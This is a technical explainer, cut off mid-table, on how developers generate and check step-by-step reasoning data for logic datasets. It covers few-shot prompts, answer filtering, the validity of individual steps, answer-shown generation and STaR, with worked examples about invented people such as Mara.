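# Generating step-by-step reasoning data for logic tasks with few-shot prompts

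## What logic datasets contain and why their reasoning steps are generated

Step-by-step reasoning data for logic tasks consists of logic problems, each with a correct answer and a written solution. Developers train language models on this data so that the models learn to work from given statements to a conclusion one step at a time. Many logic datasets contain only problems and answers, so developers commonly use a language model to write the solutions. They show the model a few solved problems, have it solve the rest, and keep every solution that ends in the correct answer. However, a solution can end in the correct answer and still contain a step that does not logically follow.

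### Premises, questions and labels

A logic task consists of premises, which are statements to take as true, and a question that should be answered from the premises alone. The correct answer in the dataset is called the label. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. The premises are a pair $\mathcal{P}=(\mathcal{F},\mathcal{R})$ of facts and rules. A fact describes a subject, such as that Sawyer has good dance skills, and a rule connects several facts, such as that dance skills and charisma together make Sawyer a successful dancer. The model has to decide whether a goal $\mathcal{G}$ is True, False or Uncertain.

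Take a problem with four premises:

1. All violinists can read music.
2. Everyone who can read music passed the theory test.
3. All choir members can read music.
4. Mara is a violinist.

The statement that Mara passed the theory test is labeled True, and two steps lead to that label. Mara is a violinist (premise 4) and all violinists can read music (premise 1), so Mara can read music. Everyone who can read music passed the theory test (premise 2), so Mara passed.

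This solution does not use premise 3, which is a distractor. Dataset builders add such statements on purpose. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) presents FLD, a dataset written by a program. Many of FLD's distractors have a logical form close to that of the needed facts, much as premise 3 copies the form of premise 1.

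Suppose the question were instead whether Mara sings in the choir. The label then depends on a convention. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises do not prove counts as false, so the label is False. Under the open-world assumption, the label is Unknown, because the premises are consistent with Mara singing in the choir and with her not singing in it. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides versions of its dataset for both assumptions. Written solutions to Unknown problems are awkward to produce because no derivation from the premises ends in "Unknown". A solution has to show that neither the statement nor its negation follows, and where no proof exists, ProofWriter stores only the word "None".

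### What makes a step valid

A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements it relies on are true. Morishita and colleagues express the opposite case in truth values: a step is invalid if some assignment of true and false makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. The most familiar valid pattern is modus ponens,

$$\frac{F \qquad F \rightarrow G}{G}$$

which reads: given $F$, and given that $F$ implies $G$, conclude $G$. With "Mara can read music" for $F$ and "Mara passed the theory test" for $G$, this is the second step of the solution above, once premise 2 has narrowed from everyone to Mara.

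Whether a reasoning step is valid doesn't depend on whether its premises are true. For example, "the Earth revolves around the sun" and "if the Earth revolves around the sun, it has no seasons" validly imply that the Earth has no seasons, even though the second premise is false. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) also gives an example with invented objects, a "Foo star" and a "Bar star", so a reader can judge the step without outside knowledge. This is why program-written datasets often read like nonsense. Their random content stops a model from answering from what it already knows.

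Here is a different solution to the problem about Mara:

> Mara can read music. Choir members can read music, so Mara is in the choir. Choir members passed the theory test, so Mara passed. The answer is True.

Most of this is sound. The first sentence follows from premises 4 and 1. That choir members passed the test follows from premises 3 and 2, and if Mara really were in the choir, her passing would follow too. The fault lies in one place, the step that puts Mara in the choir. It has the form

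$$\frac{F \rightarrow G \qquad G}{F}$$

and logicians call it affirming the consequent. Being in the choir implies reading music, but reading music does not imply being in the choir. A Mara who plays the violin, passed her test and has never sung a note makes all four premises true and the conclusion of that step false.

The final answer is still correct. An invalid step doesn't guarantee its conclusion, but the conclusion may be true anyway. Here, premises 4, 1 and 2 together prove that Mara passed the test, though the solution doesn't derive it that way.

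### A correct answer and a valid solution

If every reasoning step is valid, including the last one, which states the answer, then the answer must be correct, provided the dataset's label is correct. A wrong answer therefore means that at least one step is invalid. But a correct answer is only weak evidence that the steps are valid, because a guess can also be correct. A blind guess is right half the time when the choice is between True and False, a third of the time when Unknown is added if the labels are equally common, and a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options.

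Models can also do better than blind guessing without any reasoning. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, trained models on exam questions with the passage and question removed, leaving only the four answer options. The models still answered enough test questions correctly that the researchers set those questions apart as an "easy" subset. On the remaining questions, the best models of the time scored close to chance even with the full text. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, grade the reasoning steps themselves because a correct True or False may be guesswork.

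Their grading scheme separates validity from relevance and atomicity, which are easy to confuse with it. A step is relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies a single minimal rule. "Mara is a violinist, so she passed the theory test" is valid because the premises guarantee it, but it is not atomic because it skips the conclusion that she can read music. Adding "all choir members passed the theory test" to the good solution would introduce a valid but irrelevant step. Neither fault makes a solution unsound, though a developer may have reasons to avoid both.

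Papers also differ in what they count as a correct proof. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) accepts a proof if some path of acceptable steps connects the premises to the conclusion, even if the proof contains invalid steps off that path. A solution that wrongly places Mara in the choir, then ignores the choir and finishes through premise 2, would pass this test but fail a stricter one that requires every step to be valid. In the paper's experiments with GPT-3 models, now of historical interest, the share of correct answers tracked the share of correct proofs much more closely once the grading allowed steps that skip an intermediate conclusion.

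### Chains, teachers and students

A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Some papers call it a trace or rationale. The second solution to Mara's problem is a label-consistent invalid chain, meaning it ends in the correct answer but contains at least one invalid step.

Models write reasoning chains more reliably when they have a pattern to follow. A few-shot prompt provides that pattern through a few worked examples, each containing a problem, its written solution and its answer, followed by a new problem. Because the reasoning comes before the answer in each example, the model usually continues the text in the same order. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

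Training makes the change permanent. The model that writes the chains is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student; often the teacher is larger, but a model can also learn from its own chains. In supervised fine-tuning the student learns to reproduce given texts, here problems with their chains. It reads a problem $x$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the stored solution $z$, meaning the chain followed by the answer, more probable. Training lowers the loss

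$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,z)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\log p_\theta\left(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}\right)$$

where $D$ is the training set, $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the solution (a word or piece of a word), and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives that token after the problem and all the earlier tokens. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, set up their training this way: the student sees the question, but only the tokens of the chain and the answer count towards the loss.

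No term in this formula depends on whether a step is valid. If the flawed solution about Mara enters the training set, training raises the probability of "so Mara is in the choir" just as it would raise that of "so Mara can read music". Any check of the steps therefore has to happen before the student trains on them.

### Which datasets come with proofs

Whether a developer needs a teacher depends on the dataset. People wrote the problems in three of the best-known datasets, and programs produced most of the others. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) has 1,430 conclusions that students and researchers wrote for 487 sets of premises, each with a translation into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if". ReClor has 6,138 questions, nearly all from two graduate admission tests, the GMAT and the LSAT. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues,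 2020) has 8,678 questions from China's national civil service examination, translated into English. A later version has 15,937 entries in Chinese and English, according to the survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

| Dataset | Who wrote the problems | Labels | Step-by-step proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | A program, using sentence templates | True, False; also Unknown in the open-world version | Yes, every possible proof |
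| PrOntoQA | A program, using a small grammar | True, False | Yes, one per problem |
| FLD | A program, using sentence templates | Proved, disproved, unknown | Yes |
| ProverQA | A language model together with the solver Prover9 | True, False, Uncertain | Yes |
| Knights and Knaves | A program, using sentence templates | Knight or knave for each person | Yes |
| FOLIO | Students and researchers | True, False, Unknown | Not originally; people added them later |
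| ReClor | Authors of admission tests | One of four options | No |
| LogiQA | Authors of civil service exams | One of four options | No |

The split in the last column closely matches the one in the second column. A program that writes a logic problem can usually write the proof as well, and sometimes it writes the proof first. FLD begins with an empty tree and attaches randomly chosen deduction rules until the tree has the desired depth. The root then becomes the statement to prove, the leaves become the premises, and the nodes in between become the proof. To get a "disproved" problem, the program negates the root, and to get an "unknown" one, it deletes some of the leaves. For PrOntoQA, the dataset of Saparov and He, a program similarly invents a small hierarchy of concepts, walks up it from a starting point (Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous), and turns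 each step into a sentence of the reasoning chain.

Knights and Knaves puzzles need a separate routine to write the reasoning steps, because the direct way to solve them makes a poor explanation. The puzzles take place on an island where knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones. Each inhabitant has one of these two roles, and the task is to work out who is which from what they say. A solution assigns roles so that each person is a knight exactly when that person's statement is true. If $B_i$ stands for "person $i$ is a knight" and $S_i$ for that person's statement, this means $B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i$ holds for every $i$ from 1 to $N$, the number of people. The program of Xie and colleagues tries all $2^N$ assignments and keeps a puzzle only if exactly one of them works. A second routine then writes the reasoning chain by going through the people one at a time, assuming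 a role for each, and backing up when it meets a contradiction.

In one of their puzzles, Ella claims that she or Penelope is a knight, and Penelope claims that Ella is a knave if and only if Penelope is a knight. Suppose Ella is a knight. Then Penelope cannot be a knight, because her claim would be false, and she cannot be a knave, because her claim would be true. So Ella is a knave, which makes her claim false, and both women are knaves. The label gives each person's role, so it is harder to guess than a True or False label, and a puzzle with eight people has 256 possible assignments.

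Program-written proofs cost almost nothing to generate and, barring bugs, contain no invalid steps, but they lack natural language. Han and colleagues count 101 distinct words in ProofWriter against 4,351 in FOLIO. With ProverQA, Qi and colleagues tried to combine valid steps with natural language by using a language model and a solver. A solver, such as Prover9, Z3 or Pyke, is a program that decides by formal rules whether a statement follows from others. In ProverQA, the language model invents a background story, Prover9 works out which statements are true while the program builds the reasoning tree, and the language model then puts the formulas into words that suit the story.

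The same shortcut is hard to apply to FOLIO, even though its problems come with formulas and the researchers used an inference engine to verify the labels. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *P-FOLIO* that automatic proofs for first-order logic are hard to read and that most have no straightforward rendering in ordinary language. They had people write 1,430 proofs instead. Proofs of up to five steps took five minutes on average, and longer ones took about an hour. Since 26 per cent of the proofs have more than five steps, those averages imply about 460 hours of writing. That excludes checking the proofs and the 980 hours that went into FOLIO itself, so few developers will repeat the work for every new dataset.

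The problems in ReClor and LogiQA have no formulas, so no program or solver is available to produce their reasoning steps. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) converts ReClor to a common format but still leaves the explanation field empty, because there is nothing to put in it. The test questions in LogiQA are deductive, so someone could in principle formalise them and look for a proof, but many ReClor questions have no proof. For example, about 11 per cent of ReClor's test questions ask what would weaken an argument, and another 12 per cent ask for a flaw in one.

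According to one ReClor passage, drivers who always use headlights have fewer collisions, but making headlights compulsory does not reduce collisions overall. The task is to choose the option that best resolves this discrepancy. The correct option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law does not require it, which is a good explanation but does not follow from the passage. A reasoning chain for such a question may contain deductive steps that someone can test for validity, but choosing the best explanation is not a deductive step.

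Prompted chains are needed for problems that are written in natural language and have trustworthy answers, but for which no program can write a readable proof. Developers sometimes prompt a teacher model even when a program could write the steps. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) uses a teacher's responses to Knights and Knaves puzzles, on the theory that hard puzzles requiring no specialist knowledge bring out general habits of reasoning. A program could solve the same puzzles by backtracking, but its steps would show only that one way of reasoning.

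Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) give an early example of this approach on exam questions in *LogiCoT*. They note that LogiQA and ReClor contain no step-by-step reasoning, so they had GPT-4 write it. They then fine-tuned the much smaller LLaMA-7B on the result, together with chains for problems from other logic datasets. GPT-4 was given the label, so this is answer-shown generation. They argue that the exam chains can be trusted because GPT-4 scores well on both datasets, but a high score is evidence only that its answers are correct, and the flawed solution to Mara's problem would have earned full marks. Their human check is better evidence, since three annotators rated the logical consistency of 200 chains from the whole collection and gave them an average of 4.7 out of 5. That average doesn't show how many of the 200 contained an invalid step.

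The full procedure has six stages. First, a developer writes a few worked examples and puts them in a prompt before each unsolved problem. Second, the teacher generates one or more chains per problem, and these can differ because it picks each token partly at random. Third, an answer filter keeps only the chains whose final answer matches the label. This filter would keep both solutions to Mara's problem. Fourth, a more careful developer also checks the individual steps with a solver, a second model or human readers, and discards or repairs chains that fail. Fifth, the developer trains the student on the remaining chains, usually by supervised fine-tuning. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own chains and receives a score for each. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a step reward also depends on whether the steps are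 valid. Sixth, the developer tests the student on new problems, preferably including some that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training problems, such as problems that need longer proofs.

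## Writing the worked examples and prompting the model

The use of worked examples to obtain written reasoning dates from 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote out the reasoning for eight arithmetic word problems and used these as the examples in a few-shot prompt. Google's PaLM 540B model then solved 56.9 per cent of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, compared with 17.9 per cent when the examples gave only answers. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical.

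Wei and colleagues used the chains only to get better answers, while *STaR* (2022) turned them into training data. A model solves many problems from a few-shot prompt, trains on its solutions that reached the correct answer (and on some that it wrote after seeing the answer), and repeats the cycle. The first cycle works only if the prompted model beats chance, and GPT-2 (2019) could not get started even on arithmetic. On questions with two possible answers, many poor chains also ended in the right one. Most logic labels have two possible values, so a prompt for logic data should produce steps that someone can check as well as correct answers.

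### A prompt with two worked examples

Here is a complete prompt for the problem about Mara, under the open-world assumption:

```
Decide whether the statement is True, False or Unknown, using only
the premises. True: the premises prove the statement. False: the
premises prove its negation. Unknown: they prove neither.
```

PROBLEM
1. All bakers wake before dawn.
2. No one who wakes before dawn attends the late film.
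3. All ferry pilots wake before dawn.
4. Tomas is a baker.
Statement: Tomas attends the late film.
REASONING
Step 1. Tomas is a baker (premise 4) and all bakers wake before dawn
(premise 1), so Tomas wakes before dawn.
Step 2. Tomas wakes before dawn (step 1) and no one who wakes before
dawn attends the late film (premise 2), so Tomas does not attend the
late film.
Answer: False

PROBLEM
1. All nurses speak Welsh.
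2. Everyone who speaks Welsh can read the notice.
3. All drivers speak Welsh.
4. Ines is a nurse.
Statement: Ines is a driver.
REASONING
Step 1. Suppose Ines is the only person, and she is a nurse who speaks
Welsh, can read the notice and is not a driver. Premises 1 to 4 are
true and the statement is false, so the premises do not prove it.
Step 2. Suppose instead that Ines is also a driver, and nothing else
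changes. Premises 1 to 4 are still true and the statement is true, so
the premises do not prove its negation.
Answer: Unknown

PROBLEM
1. All violinists can read music.
2. Everyone who can read music passed the theory test.
3. All choir members can read music.
4. Mara is a violinist.
Statement: Mara passed the theory test.
REASONING
```

The prompt ends with the word "REASONING", so the most likely continuation is a first step in the same form as the worked examples. To process a whole dataset, a program replaces the final problem with each new one and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

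### Choosing the examples

A prompt doesn't need exactly eight examples. Wei and colleagues used only four for one set of algebra questions, and most of the benefit remained when they varied the number on five datasets. Another example is worth adding if it shows something the others lack, such as a different label, a different inference pattern or a longer proof.

The prompt above covers False and Unknown, so a developer should add a third example that ends in True before using it on real data. The order matters too, because several examples in a row with the same label can bias a model towards that label. Wei and colleagues suspected this effect in their coin-flip task, where a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to decide whether it is still heads up. This is one of their closest tasks to a logic problem, because the yes-or-no answer follows from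 the given statements. It was also the task on which the wording of the examples mattered most. With one co-author's chains, Google's LaMDA 137B answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. With another's, it averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 points across different orders. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

All three co-authors had written reasonable explanations of the same problems, so a developer cannot tell how well a prompt will work just by reading it. It is better to write two or three versions, try each on a hundred labeled problems, and read some of the chains before generating thousands more.

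The chosen inference patterns should include some that invite mistakes. *Position* (2025) discusses base models, which have been trained only to continue text. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," such a model would continue with "Ann had lunch". This is affirming the consequent, the same mistake as concluding that Mara is in the choir. The second worked example above invites this mistake by stating that Ines speaks Welsh and that all drivers speak Welsh, and then shows what to write instead. A developer would have to measure whether such an example makes the mistake rarer.

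Listing the rules of logic in the prompt is not enough to make a model apply them reliably. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) tests models on problems rewritten in logically equivalent forms, much as "all violinists can read music" is equivalent to "anyone who cannot read music is not a violinist". Models often changed their answers when the form changed. Adding the equivalence rules to the prompt, with explanations and formulas, brought only small and inconsistent gains. This doesn't prove that worked examples would do better.

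Proof length deserves the same attention. In another of Wei and colleagues' tasks, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. PaLM 540B was almost perfect on two-word names, like those in its examples, but scored 94.8 per cent on three-word names and 63.0 per cent on four-word names. Joining letters is much simpler than logic, but a developer whose dataset contains eight-step proofs has good reason to include at least one long example.

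### Steps, premises and the answer line

Each step in the first worked example applies one general premise to one person. A coarser version would jump from "Tomas is a baker" to "Tomas does not attend the late film". In mathematics, step size has only a modest effect on answers. When Wei and colleagues shortened their reasoning chains, LaMDA's accuracy fell from 14.3 to 11.1 per cent on GSM8K but rose slightly on three other sets of word problems. For training data, the better argument for small steps is that they are easier to check, because a reader of the coarse version has to find the missing step before judging it.

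Citing premises also helps with checking, because a checker no longer has to consider every combination of earlier statements that might have supported a step. With citations, the faulty step about Mara would have to read, "Mara can read music (step 1) and all choir members can read music (premise 3), so Mara is in the choir," which contains everything needed to find the fault. Some methods, such as ORACLE, go further and prescribe a template for each step.

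Each worked example gives the answer last, on a line with fixed wording. When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning chain after the answer, LaMDA scored 6.1 per cent on GSM8K, about the same as the 6.5 per cent it scored with no chain. The fixed wording lets a program find the answer and compare it with the label. If a chain ends with "so she must have passed", a program that looks for "Answer: True" will discard it, however good the reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, evaluated 14 models on 20 datasets and had to adapt their answer-finding program to different models and datasets.

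### Temperature and number of samples

The temperature $T$ controls how random the teacher's choice of each token is. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $s_i$, and the probability of picking that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose one token scores 2 points more than another. At a temperature of 1, the model picks it about 7 times as often, and at 0.5, about 55 times as often. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token and every sample is the same. A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the model chooses only among the most probable tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability.

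A higher temperature gives more varied chains but makes an error more likely at every step. Published temperatures for data generation include 0.75 and 1.0. A temperature near 0 makes sense only when sampling one chain per problem.

Drawing more samples per problem is riskier in logic tasks with three labels than in mathematics, because the teacher can more easily guess the correct answer. If each sample reaches the correct answer with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent samples reaches it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 94 per cent for $p=0.3$ and eight samples. For mathematics problems with numerical answers, more samples therefore produce solutions to more of the hard problems. With three labels, more samples also produce correct labels for problems that the teacher cannot solve. A teacher that guesses blindly has $p=1/3$, and eight guesses include the correct label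 96 per cent of the time. It helps to record how many samples agreed with the label, because a problem with one correct answer in eight is much more suspicious than a problem with eight.

### Chains for exam questions with four options

ReClor and LogiQA need a different layout because the task is to choose the best of four options. Wang, Jian and Yang (2024), in *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write chains for ReClor and LogiQA 2.0, an updated version of LogiQA. Their prompt contains a worked example and sets out three steps. The teacher first lists the passage's premises in its own words. It then analyzes each option and notes whether the premises support it, contradict it or are unrelated to it, citing the relevant premise by number. Finally, it compares the four analyses and names the best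 option. They sampled at temperature 0.75 and top-p 0.9. When the teacher chose the wrong option, they sometimes gave it the correct one and had it revise the chain.

The earlier LogiCoT chains of Liu and colleagues explain only why the correct option is correct. Wang, Jian and Yang argue that a student model also needs explanations of why the other options are wrong, and they tested this by training three open models with and without those explanations. They then added about 18,500 new problems, in which GPT-4 rewrites the passage so that a formerly wrong option becomes correct. They also added a training objective that brings the student's internal representations of similar option analyses closer together and pushes those of dissimilar ones apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ReClor's test questions as they added each component.

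| Student | Correct option explained | All four options explained | With rewritten problems | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 50.3 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 58.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 64.0 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 71.2 |

Explaining the wrong options added about 2 points for each student, and the gains on LogiQA 2.0 were a little smaller. The rewritten problems helped more in two of the three cases. These figures are only for answers, but human raters also scored the reasoning chains from 1 to 5. The chains scored 4.47 for completeness, compared with 2.93 for LogiCoT, but coherence, which is closer to validity, was nearly the same, at 4.41 compared with 4.37.

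One of the chains that Wang, Jian and Yang print shows how a faulty step can hide in this layout. The passage describes an experiment in which people complete abstract patterns, and the most successful people used the least energy in their brains. The question asks which hypothesis best explains this. GPT-4's chain correctly chooses option (d), that people who are good at such patterns have more energy-efficient neural connections. It rejects option (a), that the brain uses more energy at the moment of finding the right design, on the grounds that premise 2 contradicts it. Premise 2 does not contradict option (a), because it compares different people, while option (a) compares moments within one person. A person's energy use could rise at that moment and still be the lowest in the group. The chain is right to reject option (a), which is a poor explanation, but the stated reason is invalid.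 Since the chain cites its premise and ends in the correct answer, it is a label-consistent invalid chain. This can happen in any of the four analyses for each problem, though the citation makes the fault quick to find.

### What the worked examples contribute

Several experiments from 2022 and 2023 found that worked examples with invalid reasoning were almost as effective as valid ones, at least for getting correct answers.

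In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) took the eight arithmetic examples of Wei and colleagues and rewrote the chains so that the steps no longer led to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get the same answer. The researchers tested the prompts on 800 GSM8K problems with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. It solved 15.4 per cent with no chains in the examples, 48.5 per cent with valid chains and 39.5 per cent with invalid ones. Invalid chains therefore kept 81 per cent of the accuracy achieved with valid chains, and 73 per cent of the improvement over having no chains. The next version, text-davinci-003, lost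 less, falling from 54.5 to 51.5 per cent. Flan-PaLM, whose training had already included chains for such tasks, lost no accuracy.

Accuracy fell much further when the chains in the examples were about different people and numbers from their questions. In that case text-davinci-002 solved only 11.0 per cent of the problems, fewer than with no chains. Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned to reason about such problems in pretraining, and that the examples mainly set the format of the output and keep it relevant to the question.

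Their tasks were arithmetic and factual questions. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks that includes some logic, such as evaluating Boolean expressions and working out who tells the truth. They used three examples per task and tested only OpenAI's Codex. One invalid example drops a "not" from a Boolean expression on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, accuracy was highest with valid examples, slightly lower with invalid ones, and lowest with examples that gave only answers. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) includes a small test on PrOntoQA, the program-written logic dataset of Saparov and He. ChatGPT answered 74.3 per cent of the questions correctly with invalid examples, barely different from its result with valid ones.

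While preparing their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in three of the hand-written chains that earlier researchers had published for BIG-Bench Hard. One chain replaces −41 with −61 halfway through a multiplication and still arrives at the correct product for −41. Another gives a wrong position on a grid, and the third only misspells a name. Experts wrote these examples and others reused them, which suggests people stop reading carefully once the answer is right.

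Invalid examples may still be harmful when the purpose is to produce training data, because the experiments mainly measured how often the answer was correct, and training data needs valid steps too. Suppose two prompts each give 80 correct answers to 100 True-or-False problems. With the first, the teacher writes 80 valid chains and 20 invalid ones that end in the wrong answer. With the second, it writes 60 valid chains and 40 invalid ones, half of which end in the correct answer by luck. A quarter of the second prompt's correct-answer chains are therefore invalid.

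Wang, Min and colleagues examined the chains and found that in almost all cases where text-davinci-002 reached the correct answer after invalid examples, its own steps were valid. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar with valid examples: of 50 LaMDA chains with correct GSM8K answers, 48 were sound and two were right by coincidence. But these findings are about arithmetic and factual questions. A correct number such as 39 is good evidence of correct steps because invalid steps rarely produce it by chance, whereas they often produce a correct "True". The models' existing knowledge of arithmetic also protected them, and a model that knows less about a type of logic problem may rely more on the examples. Checking a handful of worked examples takes minutes, so there is little reason to risk using invalid ones.

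Valid worked examples don't guarantee valid explanations from the model either. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave models short passages containing sentences such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", mixed with distractors, and asked who hangs out with a student. A sound explanation needs only two sentences from the passage. All 16 worked examples in the prompt had sound explanations. For 250 new questions, a program checked whether each explanation agreed with the passage and whether the model's answer followed from the explanation. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, 72.8 per cent of the explanations agreed with the passage and 64.8 per cent supported the model's answer. For text-davinci-002, the figures were 91.6 and 85.2 per cent.

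Ye and Durrett also tried examples that put the explanation after the answer. InstructGPT's explanations then supported its answer 95.2 per cent of the time, but only 51.6 per cent of them agreed with the passage. A teacher model that is shown the label in its prompt may likewise misstate the facts to fit it.

These models are long out of date, and current ones would make few mistakes on two-sentence problems. The measurements still matter because, unlike a single accuracy figure, they show separately whether the answer is right, whether the chain uses the premises correctly, and whether the answer follows from the chain.

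### Copying the chains of reasoning models

Worked examples have become less necessary for getting a model to write steps at all. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that simply asking for reasoning steps later replaced them. Sprague and colleagues found that prompts with and without worked examples performed similarly on models from 2024, which had already learned to write chains during training. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to write long chains before answering, including false starts, checks and corrections. A developer can now give such a model a problem with no examples and train a student model on the chain it writes.

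*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using worked examples to rewrite a model's reasoning chains. DeepSeek had first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and the right format, but not for valid steps. It reasoned well, but its chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To give its successor, R1, a better start, DeepSeek collected thousands of problems, sampled several R1-Zero chains for each at a temperature of 1.0, and kept the readable chains that ended in the correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then used the rewritten chains as worked examples in a prompt that asked a language model to rewrite the rest, and people checked the results.

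The examples in that prompt set the style, while the reasoning came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek wanted chains written in the first person, with an attempt to understand the problem at the start and a check of the work later, and it acknowledges that the lively tone reflects its own design choices. It also used an ordinary few-shot prompt for trivial sums, with worked solutions to 5 + 4 and 1 + 2, to keep the chains for easy questions short. Logic was a small part of the larger dataset of about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek built next, with 10,395 samples (1.3 per cent) compared with 395,285 in mathematics.

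*CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote its 9,225 difficult problems and their answers, but could not supply the chains because, like many proprietary models, it does not show its full reasoning. The open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 wrote the chains instead, without seeing the answers. Its solutions average 11,121 words, compared with 52 for the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the data, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. This raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 65.8 to 70.1 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model on three larger and older collections of AI-written solutions lowered its score to between 41.9 and 59.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that those problems were too easy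 for a model that was already strong. Nearly half of the CHIMERA problems are mathematics and the rest come from other academic subjects, so the result is not evidence about logic datasets.

For logic tasks, a long chain from a reasoning model shows how to search for a proof, including how to notice a mistake and go back. However, checking every step of an 11,000-word chain takes a lot of work, and some steps will be wrong because the model tries ideas and then drops them. A few-shot prompt produces a short proof with numbered steps and cited premises, which a person or a program can check line by line. This also works with proprietary models that hide their reasoning, because the proof is part of the visible answer.

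A developer can also have a reasoning model solve the problem first, then use a few-shot prompt to rewrite its chain as short, cited steps. The rewriting prompt needs to forbid adding steps or conclusions that the original chain does not contain. DeepSeek used a similar rule when it had a model write clean solutions from R1-Zero's chains. Without this rule, if the reasoning model guessed the label, the rewriting model may fill the gap with its own step, and the proof will look more reliable than the reasoning behind it.

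## Showing the model the correct answer before it writes the steps

If the teacher cannot solve a problem, the answer filter removes all its chains for that problem, so the training set contains only solutions to easier problems. Drawing more samples recovers some of the harder problems, but many only because a chain reached the correct answer by luck. Many developers therefore use answer-shown generation, in which they put the correct answer in the prompt and ask the teacher only for the steps that lead to it.

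In the prompt about Mara, each worked example gets a line such as "Correct answer: False" between the statement and the reasoning, and the new problem gets one too. A program deletes this line before training, so the student trains on the problem and the chain without the hint the teacher received.

*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that putting the correct answer straight after the question, in a prompt with eight worked examples, raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 59.98 to 79.37 per cent. In a comparison of some of the chains, most of the benefit came from PaLM correcting a wrong step or adding a missing one, although a model given the answer can also simply copy it onto the last line.

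"True" is a much weaker hint than a number, and the same experiments give some reason for caution about true-or-false answers. An 11-billion-parameter student, T5 XXL, scored 21.99 per cent on GSM8K after training on PaLM's chains and 8.11 per cent after training on answers alone. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, PaLM's chains lowered its score slightly, from 68.12 to 67.15 per cent, whereas chains written by people raised it to 71.98. The student had fewer problems to learn from when it trained on PaLM's chains, but that was also true on GSM8K, where its score rose.

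### STaR and its second attempt

*STaR* uses the label only where the model has already failed. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and acts as both teacher and student. The loop runs as follows:

1. The current model reads a few worked examples and a new problem, then writes a chain and an answer.
2. If the answer equals the label, the chain goes into the training set.
3. If not, the model tries again with the label as a hint. In multiple-choice problems, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option.
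4. If the second chain ends in the label, it also goes into the training set, but without the hint.
5. The original model, rather than the latest version, trains on all the chains from this round. The newly trained model then starts again at step 1.

The loop stops when accuracy stops improving. Without the second attempt, this happens early because problems the model never solves never enter its training data.

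The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J. CommonsenseQA consists of questions about everyday knowledge with five options each.

| Test | Trained on answers only | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
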